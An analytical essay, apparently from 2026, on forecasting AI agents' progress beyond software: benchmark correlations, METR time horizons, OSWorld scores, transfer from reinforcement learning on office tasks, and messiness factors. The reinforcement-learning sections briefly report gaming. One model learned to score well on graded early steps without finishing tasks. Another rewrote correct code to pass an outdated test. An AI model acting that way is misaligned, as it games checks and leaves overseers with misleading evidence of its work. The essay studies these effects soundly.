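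A weak correlation among models of the same age wouldn't rule out a single ability behind their scores. Leading developers may have reached about the same general level, in which case small differences in training would decide which model ranks higher on each test. Rankings can change even between coding tests. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did better than an older Qwen coding model on SWE-bench but much worse at code completion. Some models that developers had tuned for programming agents did worse than the original models on several other coding tests. Across larger differences in capability, stronger models were still better at most tasks.

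### Allowing for size and several abilities

Model size, like release date, can make scores on different tests correlate. Larger models are better at almost everything, so a general factor may be little more than an indirect measure of size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examines whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are supposed to. It uses a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns applied this statistical model to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappeared. The remaining abilities also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

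This weakens the case that models have a single general ability like the one psychologists infer from human tests. It matters less for forecasting, because if making models larger improves both coding and sales, the two should rise together whether the common cause is called size or intelligence. But developers now get a good part of their gains from reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, and those gains may not carry over to other tasks as widely as the gains from size.

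A version of the ECI from the summer of 2026 estimates four abilities for each model instead of one: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work and the kind of question answering that older benchmarks test. It is considerably better than a single-ability version at predicting scores that were not used to fit it. The benchmarks that best define the agentic ability include SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects.

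This suggests that a forecaster should give more weight to long software tasks than to science questions when predicting how agents will do at other long projects. But the four abilities are tentative, because 94% of the possible scores are missing. Repeated runs of the analysis agreed on what the abilities were only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. Software and freelance scores could also fall under the same ability because developers began to improve both at around the same time.

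### Which kinds of work the benchmarks cover

Any analysis of these scores can only describe the kinds of task that someone has turned into a benchmark. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work that people do in the United States. The researchers sampled about 10,000 of the tasks and used a language model to match them to occupations and skills in O\*NET, a government database of jobs. In a check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

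The benchmark tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the matched examples and legal work 0.3%, even though the researchers estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The shares depend on which benchmarks the researchers included, but the imbalance is large enough that a different selection would probably not remove it.

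The benchmarks' coverage of skills was similarly uneven. Getting information and working with computers dominated, although together they represent less than 5% of employment when jobs are weighted by how much they use each skill. Dealing with other people is part of most jobs but was largely absent from the benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration to researchers' preference for tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. The ECI has a similar restriction, as it needs scores between 0 and 1 and leaves out benchmarks that rank models by people's preferences. This matters more than a random gap in coverage would, because the median correlation of 0.68 comes from tasks that differ in subject but mostly have a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Performance on work that lacks these features, such as founding a startup, could correlate much less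 with coding performance.

Developers also choose what to train on with benchmarks in mind, and researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models" for this reason. It suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons might be a shared artefact. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration if the same choices shaped both.

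### From a coding score to untested work

If 0.68 is treated as an ordinary correlation, a coding score accounts for about 46% of the variance in scores on a benchmark from another category. Using the coding score then reduces the typical prediction error by 27%, which is useful but leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 0.68 figure also comes from models released over several years. For two models released in the same month with similar coding scores, those scores are a poor guide to which would be better at something else.

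Several scores predict a model's other scores better than one does. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the results of 27 newly released models using only older models' data and a few scores from each new model. The median error was 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 with ten. But these predictions relied on other models' earlier results on the same benchmarks, which show how difficult each benchmark is. When the researchers removed most of those results for a benchmark, their predictions became less accurate.

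A model that scores much higher on coding than its predecessor will probably also be better at most other tasks with a clear goal. But if no model has been tested on those tasks, you can't tell from the coding score whether the new model will succeed at 5% of them or 50%. Estimating that requires testing at least a few models on them.

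## How far behind software are other domains, and are they improving as fast?

In early 2025, AI agents were much worse at operating a computer through its screen than at writing code, but they were improving at about the same pace. This was one finding of METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics contests, programming puzzles, computer use, videos and Tesla's driving software. METR chose benchmarks where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and where many leading models had public scores.

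### Getting a horizon from a single score

METR knows which of its own software tasks each model passed, but most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage for each benchmark. Where a leaderboard also gave scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where it gave only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

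OSWorld, a set of short jobs on a desktop computer, is an example. According to Epoch AI, the median task takes people about 112 seconds. People succeed at only 72.36% of the tasks, so METR divides their times by 0.7236 to allow for failed attempts, which gives about 2.6 minutes. If every task took exactly that long, a model with a score of *s* would have a horizon of

$$h = 2.6 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{\ln(s/(1-s))/0.6}$$

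With its score of 35.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a horizon of about 1.3 minutes. METR's calculation applies the same principle to the whole range of task lengths.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the assumed slope. If the true slope were 1.2, there would be half as many doublings between any two scores, so the doubling time would be twice as long. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut used for the OSWorld estimate usually gave horizons within 25% of the full method. But when METR tried it on mathematics contests, science questions and programming puzzles, it made growth look faster each time than the more detailed data did.

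### What METR found in 2025

Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes, with some longer, and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for the mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, was among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of this group, so its trend doesn't seem to be an outlier.

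Time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they grew at a similar rate and were about two years behind. METR suggested that poor tools might explain some of the difference. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had made a sound plan. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

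Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It concluded that AI might reach horizons of days to weeks within five years, even in domains where it could replace people for only seconds or minutes at the time.

### When length doesn't predict difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR found that this is only weakly true of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean it can do 1,000 minutes of human work.

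One possible reason is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. METR tested this by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video matter. The length of the relevant parts made almost no difference either. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. A person can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of human working time.

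Price doesn't predict difficulty well either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR found this surprising, because the jobs resemble other software tasks where length predicts difficulty well. So an agent that goes from completing $100 jobs to completing $1,000 jobs hasn't necessarily become ten times as capable.

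*Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons on a wider set of tasks, with models answering without writing out their reasoning. It found a doubling time of 373 days, about twice METR's, and noisy signs that growth differs between domains. According to the paper, an estimated horizon is mostly noise on benchmarks where task length hardly affects success. The slower pace also isn't good evidence that progress outside software is slow, because the models had fewer aids than in METR's tests as well as different tasks.

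Many of a founder's decisions might also be hard for reasons other than how long they take. Choosing a price can take a minute and still be harder than writing a long market report, which may be mostly routine.

### Computer use after 2025

Computer use is the best available test of METR's finding because researchers kept measuring it. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented a revised version of OSWorld in July 2025. The table shows scores from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, and the horizons those scores imply under the simplified formula above.

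| Model | Date of result | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.8% | 1.3 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 43.9% | 1.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | 4.7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% | 7.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |

Anthropic released the first of these models in February 2025 and the last in June 2026. In those just under 16 months, the implied horizon rose about 16-fold, doubling about every four months. That is close to the pace METR found for software.

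In December 2025, a system from the company Simular reached 72.6%, slightly above the human success rate, by making ten attempts at each task and selecting one. By the following summer, the benchmark could hardly distinguish the best models. R&D World (2026) lists developers' own scores for five models, ranging only from 78.7% to 85.4%. Small differences in scores near the top also greatly change the implied horizon. The best system on Yutori's list, an agent framework that can also write code, scored 90.2%, which would mean a horizon of 34 minutes.

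A correct final result can also hide mistakes along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and checked whether agents achieved them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Inaccurate clicks, a problem METR had noted in 2025, were still among the failures.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes a much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an old report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent should ask the user about an inconsistency in the records before submitting the claim.

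This comes closer than most software benchmarks to work that depends on context. The necessary information exists but isn't in the instructions, and the agent also has to notice changes and decide when to ask for help. However, a program plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts, and the researchers can reset the whole environment.

The benchmark has about 27 checks per task and two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every check, and partial credit is the average share of checks passed, weighted by importance.

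| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | Benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Benchmark's developers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
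| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |

Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Opus 5 twice at the same settings on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard without explaining the difference between the entries. A change in the benchmark may be responsible. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, reports that the June and August releases have different tasks and grading, and that Anthropic modified both for its Fable 5.1 run. Anthropic's launch table, reproduced on the blog of the software company Vellum, gives Opus 5 a full completion rate of 39.6%.

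Even allowing for these differences, the best full completion rate roughly doubled within a few months. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% partial credit in a simulation at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks and didn't give a full completion rate, so these results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

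Partial credit makes agents look closer to replacing a person than they are. Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on tasks it failed to complete, but an expense claim with the wrong amount might be worth less than no claim. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents usually managed individual actions but failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

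### Has computer use caught up?

The two versions of OSWorld provide a check on the slope that METR had to assume. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on tasks of about 2.6 minutes and 20.6% on tasks of about 96 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.61 for GPT-5.5 and 0.64 for Sonnet 4.6, all close to METR's 0.6. The slopes for three Chinese models are steeper, at 0.77 to 0.87, because they did nearly as well as the others on the short tasks but much worse on the long ones. At a slope of 0.8, the doubling time in the earlier table would be a little over five months, which is still within METR's range for software.

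METR warned that comparing two benchmarks this way is unreliable because their tasks can differ in more than length, as they do here. Opus 4.7's overall score on OSWorld 2.0 implies a horizon of 17 minutes and a success rate of about 38% on a half-hour task. But it succeeded on no more than 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and completed none longer than 163 minutes. Many of the shorter tasks were evidently hard for reasons other than length, so the horizons below are only rough.

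METR's results put the computer-use horizon at about two minutes in March 2025. Doubling every four months, as METR's finding suggested, would have raised it to about 32 minutes by July 2026. The two OSWorld 2.0 scores of Opus 5, released that month, imply horizons of 39 and 74 minutes, so the computer-use horizon grew at least that fast. Software horizons were in the same range between late 2024 and early 2025, so computer use was still more than a year behind.

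The ratio between the two horizons has probably not fallen much either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's software horizon of one hour was about 46 times its implied computer-use horizon. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon of 12 hours was about 94 times the computer-use horizon of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released the same month. Because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, that ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to 500. If Todd is right that the strongest models of late 2026 had software horizons of 30 to 40 hours, those horizons were about 30 to 40 times Fable 5.1's computer-use horizon.

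These figures suggest that other domains are far behind software but improving as fast or nearly as fast. But developers can copy and reset a virtual desktop during training, which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes as an advantage of software, and they can't do this with a market. The computer-use trend is therefore better evidence of how well agents will handle a founder's spreadsheets than of how well they will handle customers.

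### Driving and robots

Driving is the clearest example of slower progress in METR's study. METR used reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars travel before the driver has to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers occur at a constant rate, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that needs a takeover once an hour on average would have a horizon of about 42 minutes.

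To complete 99.9% of hour-long trips without a takeover, that car would need to average about 1,000 hours between takeovers. Getting there would take about ten doublings, or almost 17 years at Tesla's pace of one doubling every 20 months. At one doubling every four months, it would take a little over three years.

However, this is weak evidence about driving in general. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR's series ends in 2025, so it can't show whether progress has sped up since. Tesla's software is also specialised, so we can learn little from it about how quickly a general language model would improve at a hard real-world task.

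Robotics results from November 2026 are more directly relevant because they come from language models. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot through household and industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched less than three months earlier, scored 46.1.

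The nine models did well when they could solve a problem by writing code for movement, and badly when the robot had to grasp something. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

Better tools can also improve results substantially without any change to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes a separate experiment in which Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After the researchers let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten and took 4 minutes. A domain that lags because of poor tools could therefore catch up suddenly. But the humanoid benchmark is new and simulated, and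 neither experiment measures a rate of improvement that can be compared with software's.

### Which domains are missing

The domains with little or no data may matter most for this question. METR says that OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, was almost its only example of a domain with a short horizon, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Computer use has since kept pace with software, but it is only one domain, and developers have worked hard to improve it. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly don't test.

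The choice of benchmarks may also make progress look faster than it is. Researchers have little reason to publish a benchmark if they expect no improvement on it for years, and METR notes that its data may favour domains where progress was about to happen. OSWorld 2.0 fits this pattern because scores rose quickly soon after its release.

Some of the human times are also rough. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, and for programming puzzles he used his approximate times from preparing for job interviews. Errors that are larger for harder tasks would distort the growth rates, as they would for METR's software tasks. METR also found that its trends were fairly sensitive to the assumed spread of task lengths.

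AI can surpass people at similar tasks many years apart. METR gives the example of chess, where computers surpassed people in 1997, and Go, where they did so only in 2016. METR also expects real tasks to be harder for AI than benchmarks in the same domain, but it doesn't know whether that difference is a constant factor or grows over time.

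## Does training on checkable tasks improve other kinds of work?

Agents have improved at operating a computer about as fast as they have at software tasks. Practice on code may have taught them habits that also help on a desktop, or developers may have trained them on both. Which explanation is right matters for a founder's work, because developers can't build practice markets the way they can build thousands of practice desktops.

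Rising benchmark scores don't show whether training on checkable tasks improves other kinds of work, because developers may have trained on many kinds of task at once. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning. That year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, but those questions also have easily checked answers.

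Researchers can separate the explanations by training a copy of a model on one kind of task, then testing both the copy and the original on a different kind. If the copy does better by more than chance, the training caused the improvement, which is called transfer. Transfer should be large if a single ability underlies most of what models do, and small if each ability needs its own training.

### How reinforcement learning works

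Reinforcement learning on a checkable task needs an environment where the model can attempt the task, and a program, called a grader, that scores the result. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical setup, except that their tasks come from office work instead of code. In one task, the model had to plan a student's courses under a set of rules. The model made eight attempts at each training task, with some randomness so that they differed. The grader then inspected the final state of the files and scored each attempt by the fraction of criteria it met, so an attempt that met eight of ten scored 0.8.

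The training procedure compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the usual form of this method, attempt *i* gets the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its score, *r̄* is the group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in attempts with a positive value become more likely and those in attempts with a negative value become less likely. If one attempt in eight passes a pass-or-fail test, it gets a value of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. Nobody has to explain to the model what the successful attempt did right.

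If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens 43% of the time when the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and 92% of the time when it has a 1% chance. Training on tasks that are far too hard therefore wastes almost all the effort.

Mehta and colleagues ran into this problem. Even with four attempts per task, their model fully completed only 16.8% of the tasks. They therefore first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They also gave partial credit and a small reward for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still score up to 0.40 if it used enough tools and finished normally. With these changes, at least one attempt scored above zero on 82.7% of the tasks.

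A model trained this way learns whatever raises its score, which may not be what the developer wanted. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers also scored the early parts of each attempt. The model got better at those parts instead of at finishing the task, so the researchers stopped scoring them.

### Why code is easier to train on than strategy

The office experiment used 363 training tasks, so one pass with eight attempts at each required 2,904 scored attempts. That is easy to arrange when the environment is a set of files that a computer can copy and reset. If each attempt were a three-month trial of a new business, one pass would take 726 years with the trials run one after another, and running them all in parallel would require 2,904 businesses.

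Random noise also makes training harder. Suppose a model writes sales emails, and its better ones win a customer 3% of the time and its worse ones 2%. In a group of eight, there is about an 82% chance that no email wins a customer, and the model learns nothing from that group. When one better email and one worse email go out and exactly one makes a sale, training rewards the better one only 60% of the time. The model would still improve on average, and a large online shop that sends a million emails a week has enough data to train on. So persuasion is trainable where many people respond quickly, but a founder trying to win over a dozen purchasing managers has far less data.

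Strategy is even harder, because it is often unclear which decision caused the result. If a firm fails after two years, the cause might be its prices, its first hire or a recession, and the grader has only one result by which to judge hundreds of choices. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* gave choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning can't easily be used, because success is too poorly defined or takes too long to confirm.

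Even in office work, the need for a grader limits which tasks developers can include. Mehta and colleagues excluded 27 of their 430 initial tasks because they failed to run the same way each time or depended on outside services with usage limits, such as maps and financial data. The excluded tasks included some of those most closely tied to a changing outside world.

### From office work to software

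Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weights model, on office tasks such as working with spreadsheets, documents and calendars and browsing the web. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The training included no software engineering tasks. The researchers tested the model on 40 office tasks they had held out of training and on five outside benchmarks, whose tasks and graders they had also left out.

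| Test | Kind of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks using many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service conversations | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in software repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
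| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most interesting because the training included no software tasks and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With 731 tasks, the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10 points for the 5.8-point gain. The Toolathlon result is weaker evidence of transfer because the training environments reused some of Toolathlon's tools, and the researchers considered Toolathlon scores when they chose which model to train and which to imitate.

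*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the same scores for the same model and number of training tasks. The two papers, both from August 2026, therefore appear to describe one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. All the authors work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits if customers believe that office tasks improve models at everything. The scores are still worth considering, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want another group to repeat the experiment.

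Roughly a quarter of the improvement on office tasks carried over to SWE-Bench Pro, if both gains are converted into time horizons using METR's average slope of 0.6. By this measure, the time horizon doubled about twice on office tasks and rose by about half a doubling on SWE-Bench Pro. The estimate is rough because the office test had only 40 tasks, and its true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

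If a quarter of the gains carried over, that would be enough to matter, but the two kinds of task would still improve at very different rates. If developers trained on only one kind and its time horizon doubled every four months, the time horizon for the other kind would double every 16 months. The gap would be smaller if developers also made models larger or trained directly on the second kind of task.

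### What the model seems to have learned

The researchers compared the two versions on the same tasks to find out why the trained one did better. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3% after training. It made about as many searches as before but reread less, and the average number of lines it added fell from about 416 to 112. Shorter changes aren't always better, but the files the trained model edited also overlapped more with those edited in the official solutions.

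In two examples, the trained model avoided a mistake that the original model made. In a Toolathlon task, the models had to calculate what share of clicks on a homepage led to a store view. The original model divided clicks by store views and got rates above 100%. It noted that this was strange but continued anyway. The trained model divided store views by clicks. In a software task, the original model correctly wrote code that preserved certain characters, then found an old test that required the opposite and changed its code to pass the test. The trained model recognised that the test was out of date.

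Ritchie and colleagues think these cases have a common cause, which they call goal-directed execution. A model that has it chooses sensible intermediate goals, keeps track of what it has found, remembers the overall requirements while fixing a local problem, and checks that the work is done. This resembles METR's original suggestion that time horizons measure the ability to carry out a long chain of steps without losing track of the goal. If that ability is what transfers, it should help an AI founder run a firm, which involves many such chains, but it would help less with knowing which product to build.

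However, the examples don't show how common these improvements are. The researchers looked only at tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed, and described the clearest cases. They count 12 such tasks among the held-out office tasks, but the trained model's published score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means it passed only 11. At least some of the 12 must therefore come from different runs than the published scores.

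Part of the gain may simply come from the model handing in work that a grader could score, since the reward for effort encouraged it to use more tools and to finish. In an earlier set of results, the model's score on Toolathlon's office category rose from zero to 16.5%, which could easily happen this way. Its finance and shopping scores rose by 10 to 12 points from much higher starting points, so a greater willingness to attempt the task is a less likely reason for those gains.

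A more serious problem is that the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning separately from the warm-up. The model may have learned its better habits during the warm-up, by imitating Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 had acquired those habits from training on code, the office experiment would partly be transferring software skills back to software tasks. Comparing the results with those from the warm-up alone would help to settle this.

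When Mehta and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for a second and third pass through the same tasks, performance didn't improve and eventually fell. They suspect the model was overfitting, or learning details of particular tasks that don't help elsewhere. Even the version they reported did slightly worse on two parts of BFCL-V4, including the one that tests for hallucination.

### Does software training help with office work?

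The office experiment tests transfer in the opposite direction from the question about startups, which is whether training on software makes a model better at other work. Transfer may be stronger in one direction than the other. Office tasks might teach a model to cope with scattered information and conflicting requirements, while a well-specified programming task might mostly teach it programming.

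Developers do a lot of training on code, but there is less published evidence than one might expect on whether it improves other kinds of work. Mehta and colleagues write that most open research of this kind trains on a single domain, usually code or mathematics, and reports improvements in that same domain. As an earlier section describes, several models tuned for programming agents did worse than the original models on other coding tests, which gives some reason to doubt that narrow training improves more distant work such as sales.

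Transfer may depend more on the structure of the training tasks than on their subject. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of four training environments in which models kept more of their ability in other domains if they had trained with richer observations and over longer sequences of actions. These features mattered more than how realistic the environment was or how similar it looked to the test. If so, week-long projects in large, untidy repositories might prepare models for business work better than short programming puzzles would. But the study experimentally varied only the richness of the observations, so the longer sequences may not have caused the improvement.

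The same group's earlier work fits this idea. After training in a simulated company called CoreCraft, a different model improved on tool-use benchmarks it hadn't trained on. Like the office experiment, though, this only shows transfer between kinds of work that have a grader. To find out whether the benefit extends to the judgement a founder needs, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on software tasks and another on an equal amount of business tasks, then compare their decisions about real customers. Ritchie and colleagues didn't run even the simpler test of comparing training on their office tasks with an equal amount of software training.

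### Rewards for work that is hard to check

Developers can also try to extend reinforcement learning to harder work by grading with a rubric instead of a program. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or another model applies. Ritchie and colleagues report that a small model trained on roughly a thousand expert-written rubrics got better at following instructions on benchmarks it was not trained on.

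Following instructions is a favourable case, because an expert can usually list in advance what a good answer must contain. A rubric for a business plan could require a price, an estimate of the market and a description of the main competitors. A model trained with this rubric would learn to write complete plans. But the rubric couldn't reward the right price unless its author already knew what customers would pay, or the model grading the plans could accurately predict it.

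So the value of such training depends on how good the judge is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Most of these proposals can't be checked automatically, and a poor choice can waste months of work. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, limited to pairs where the raters were strongly confident in their preference. For each pair, a model must pick the proposal the raters preferred.

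Human researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval for its score is about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than guessing and very probably did worse than the researchers. In the same month, Fable 5 scored 86% on the original OSWorld, above the human success rate.

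The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones work. A model that chose good proposals that the experts rejected would score badly. But founders also largely have to judge plausible proposals before anyone knows the results, so the test is closer to that part of their job than most benchmarks are.

If a judge is right 60% of the time, polling 25 copies of it may not help much, because copies of the same model tend to share the same mistakes. If 25 judges of that quality made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make matters worse, since a model that is rewarded for a kind of proposal the judge overrates will learn to produce more of it, just as the office model learned to do well on the stretches that the researchers scored.

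### Open-ended research

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers two tasks of this kind, chosen because they are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* coverage, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

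Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement, because a model could write flawless code for a test that measures the wrong thing or repeats an existing one. How bad a result of zero useful designs is depends on how many the staff scored. With ten designs, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 26%, while with a hundred it would be at most about 3%. It also depends on how often METR's staff would find a colleague's first proposal useful, since people reject many of each other's research ideas too. The philosophy task has the advantage of comparing models directly with people, although the right grade for a philosophical argument is a matter of opinion.

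These results are evidence of a level gap in judgement, but without older models' scores we can't tell whether there is also a rate gap. Fable 5's 60% could be the start of a rapid rise, as the first scores on OSWorld were. But developers could raise OSWorld scores by training models directly on simulated desktops, and they have no equally good way to train a model's taste in research or business ideas.

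## How well do agents do on software work that needs more context?

Judging research proposals differs from coding both in subject and in how hard the work is to check, so either difference could explain a model's poor results on it. Comparing different kinds of software work rules out the difference in subject. An agent that can fix a bug in a small, clean test environment may do worse in a ten-year-old project, where the request is incomplete and a person decides whether the change is good enough. If so, a lack of programming skill can't fully explain the worse results.

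### Messier tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the current version of the paper that introduced time horizons, lists 16 features, called messiness factors, that might make real work harder for AI than METR's tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in METR's longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

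One factor is whether the agent can use up something it can't replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. Another is whether a weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake that can't be undone in the first half of the work. Other factors include environments that change while the agent does nothing, effects that the agent can't confidently trace to its own actions, opponents who exploit poor play, and scoring rules that the instructions only partly explain.

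METR's tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. By a rough count, taking a startup from an idea to its first hundred customers would score 14, because every factor applies except the two about agents modifying or improving themselves.

Among tasks that take people equally long, each additional messiness factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On METR's curve, with its average slope of 0.6, a success rate near 50% drops by the same amount when a task takes people about 1.5 times as long. A task with a messiness score of 8 would then be about as hard as a task of average messiness that takes people six times as long. For a score of 14, it would be about 60 times as long, which is equivalent to two years of progress if horizons double every four months. But the estimate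 for a score of 14 extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR measured, and even among those tasks, messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not explain.

The 8-point figure may also be too high, because the researchers tended to pick factors they thought models of the time struggled with. Messiness that makes a task harder for people doesn't always make it harder for a model. In one test, the researchers gave files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24 to find a fact, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing because the report's real name was slightly different, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

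Models improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is evidence against slower progress on messier tasks, but none of the tasks was nearly as messy as running a business.

### Two hours for whom?

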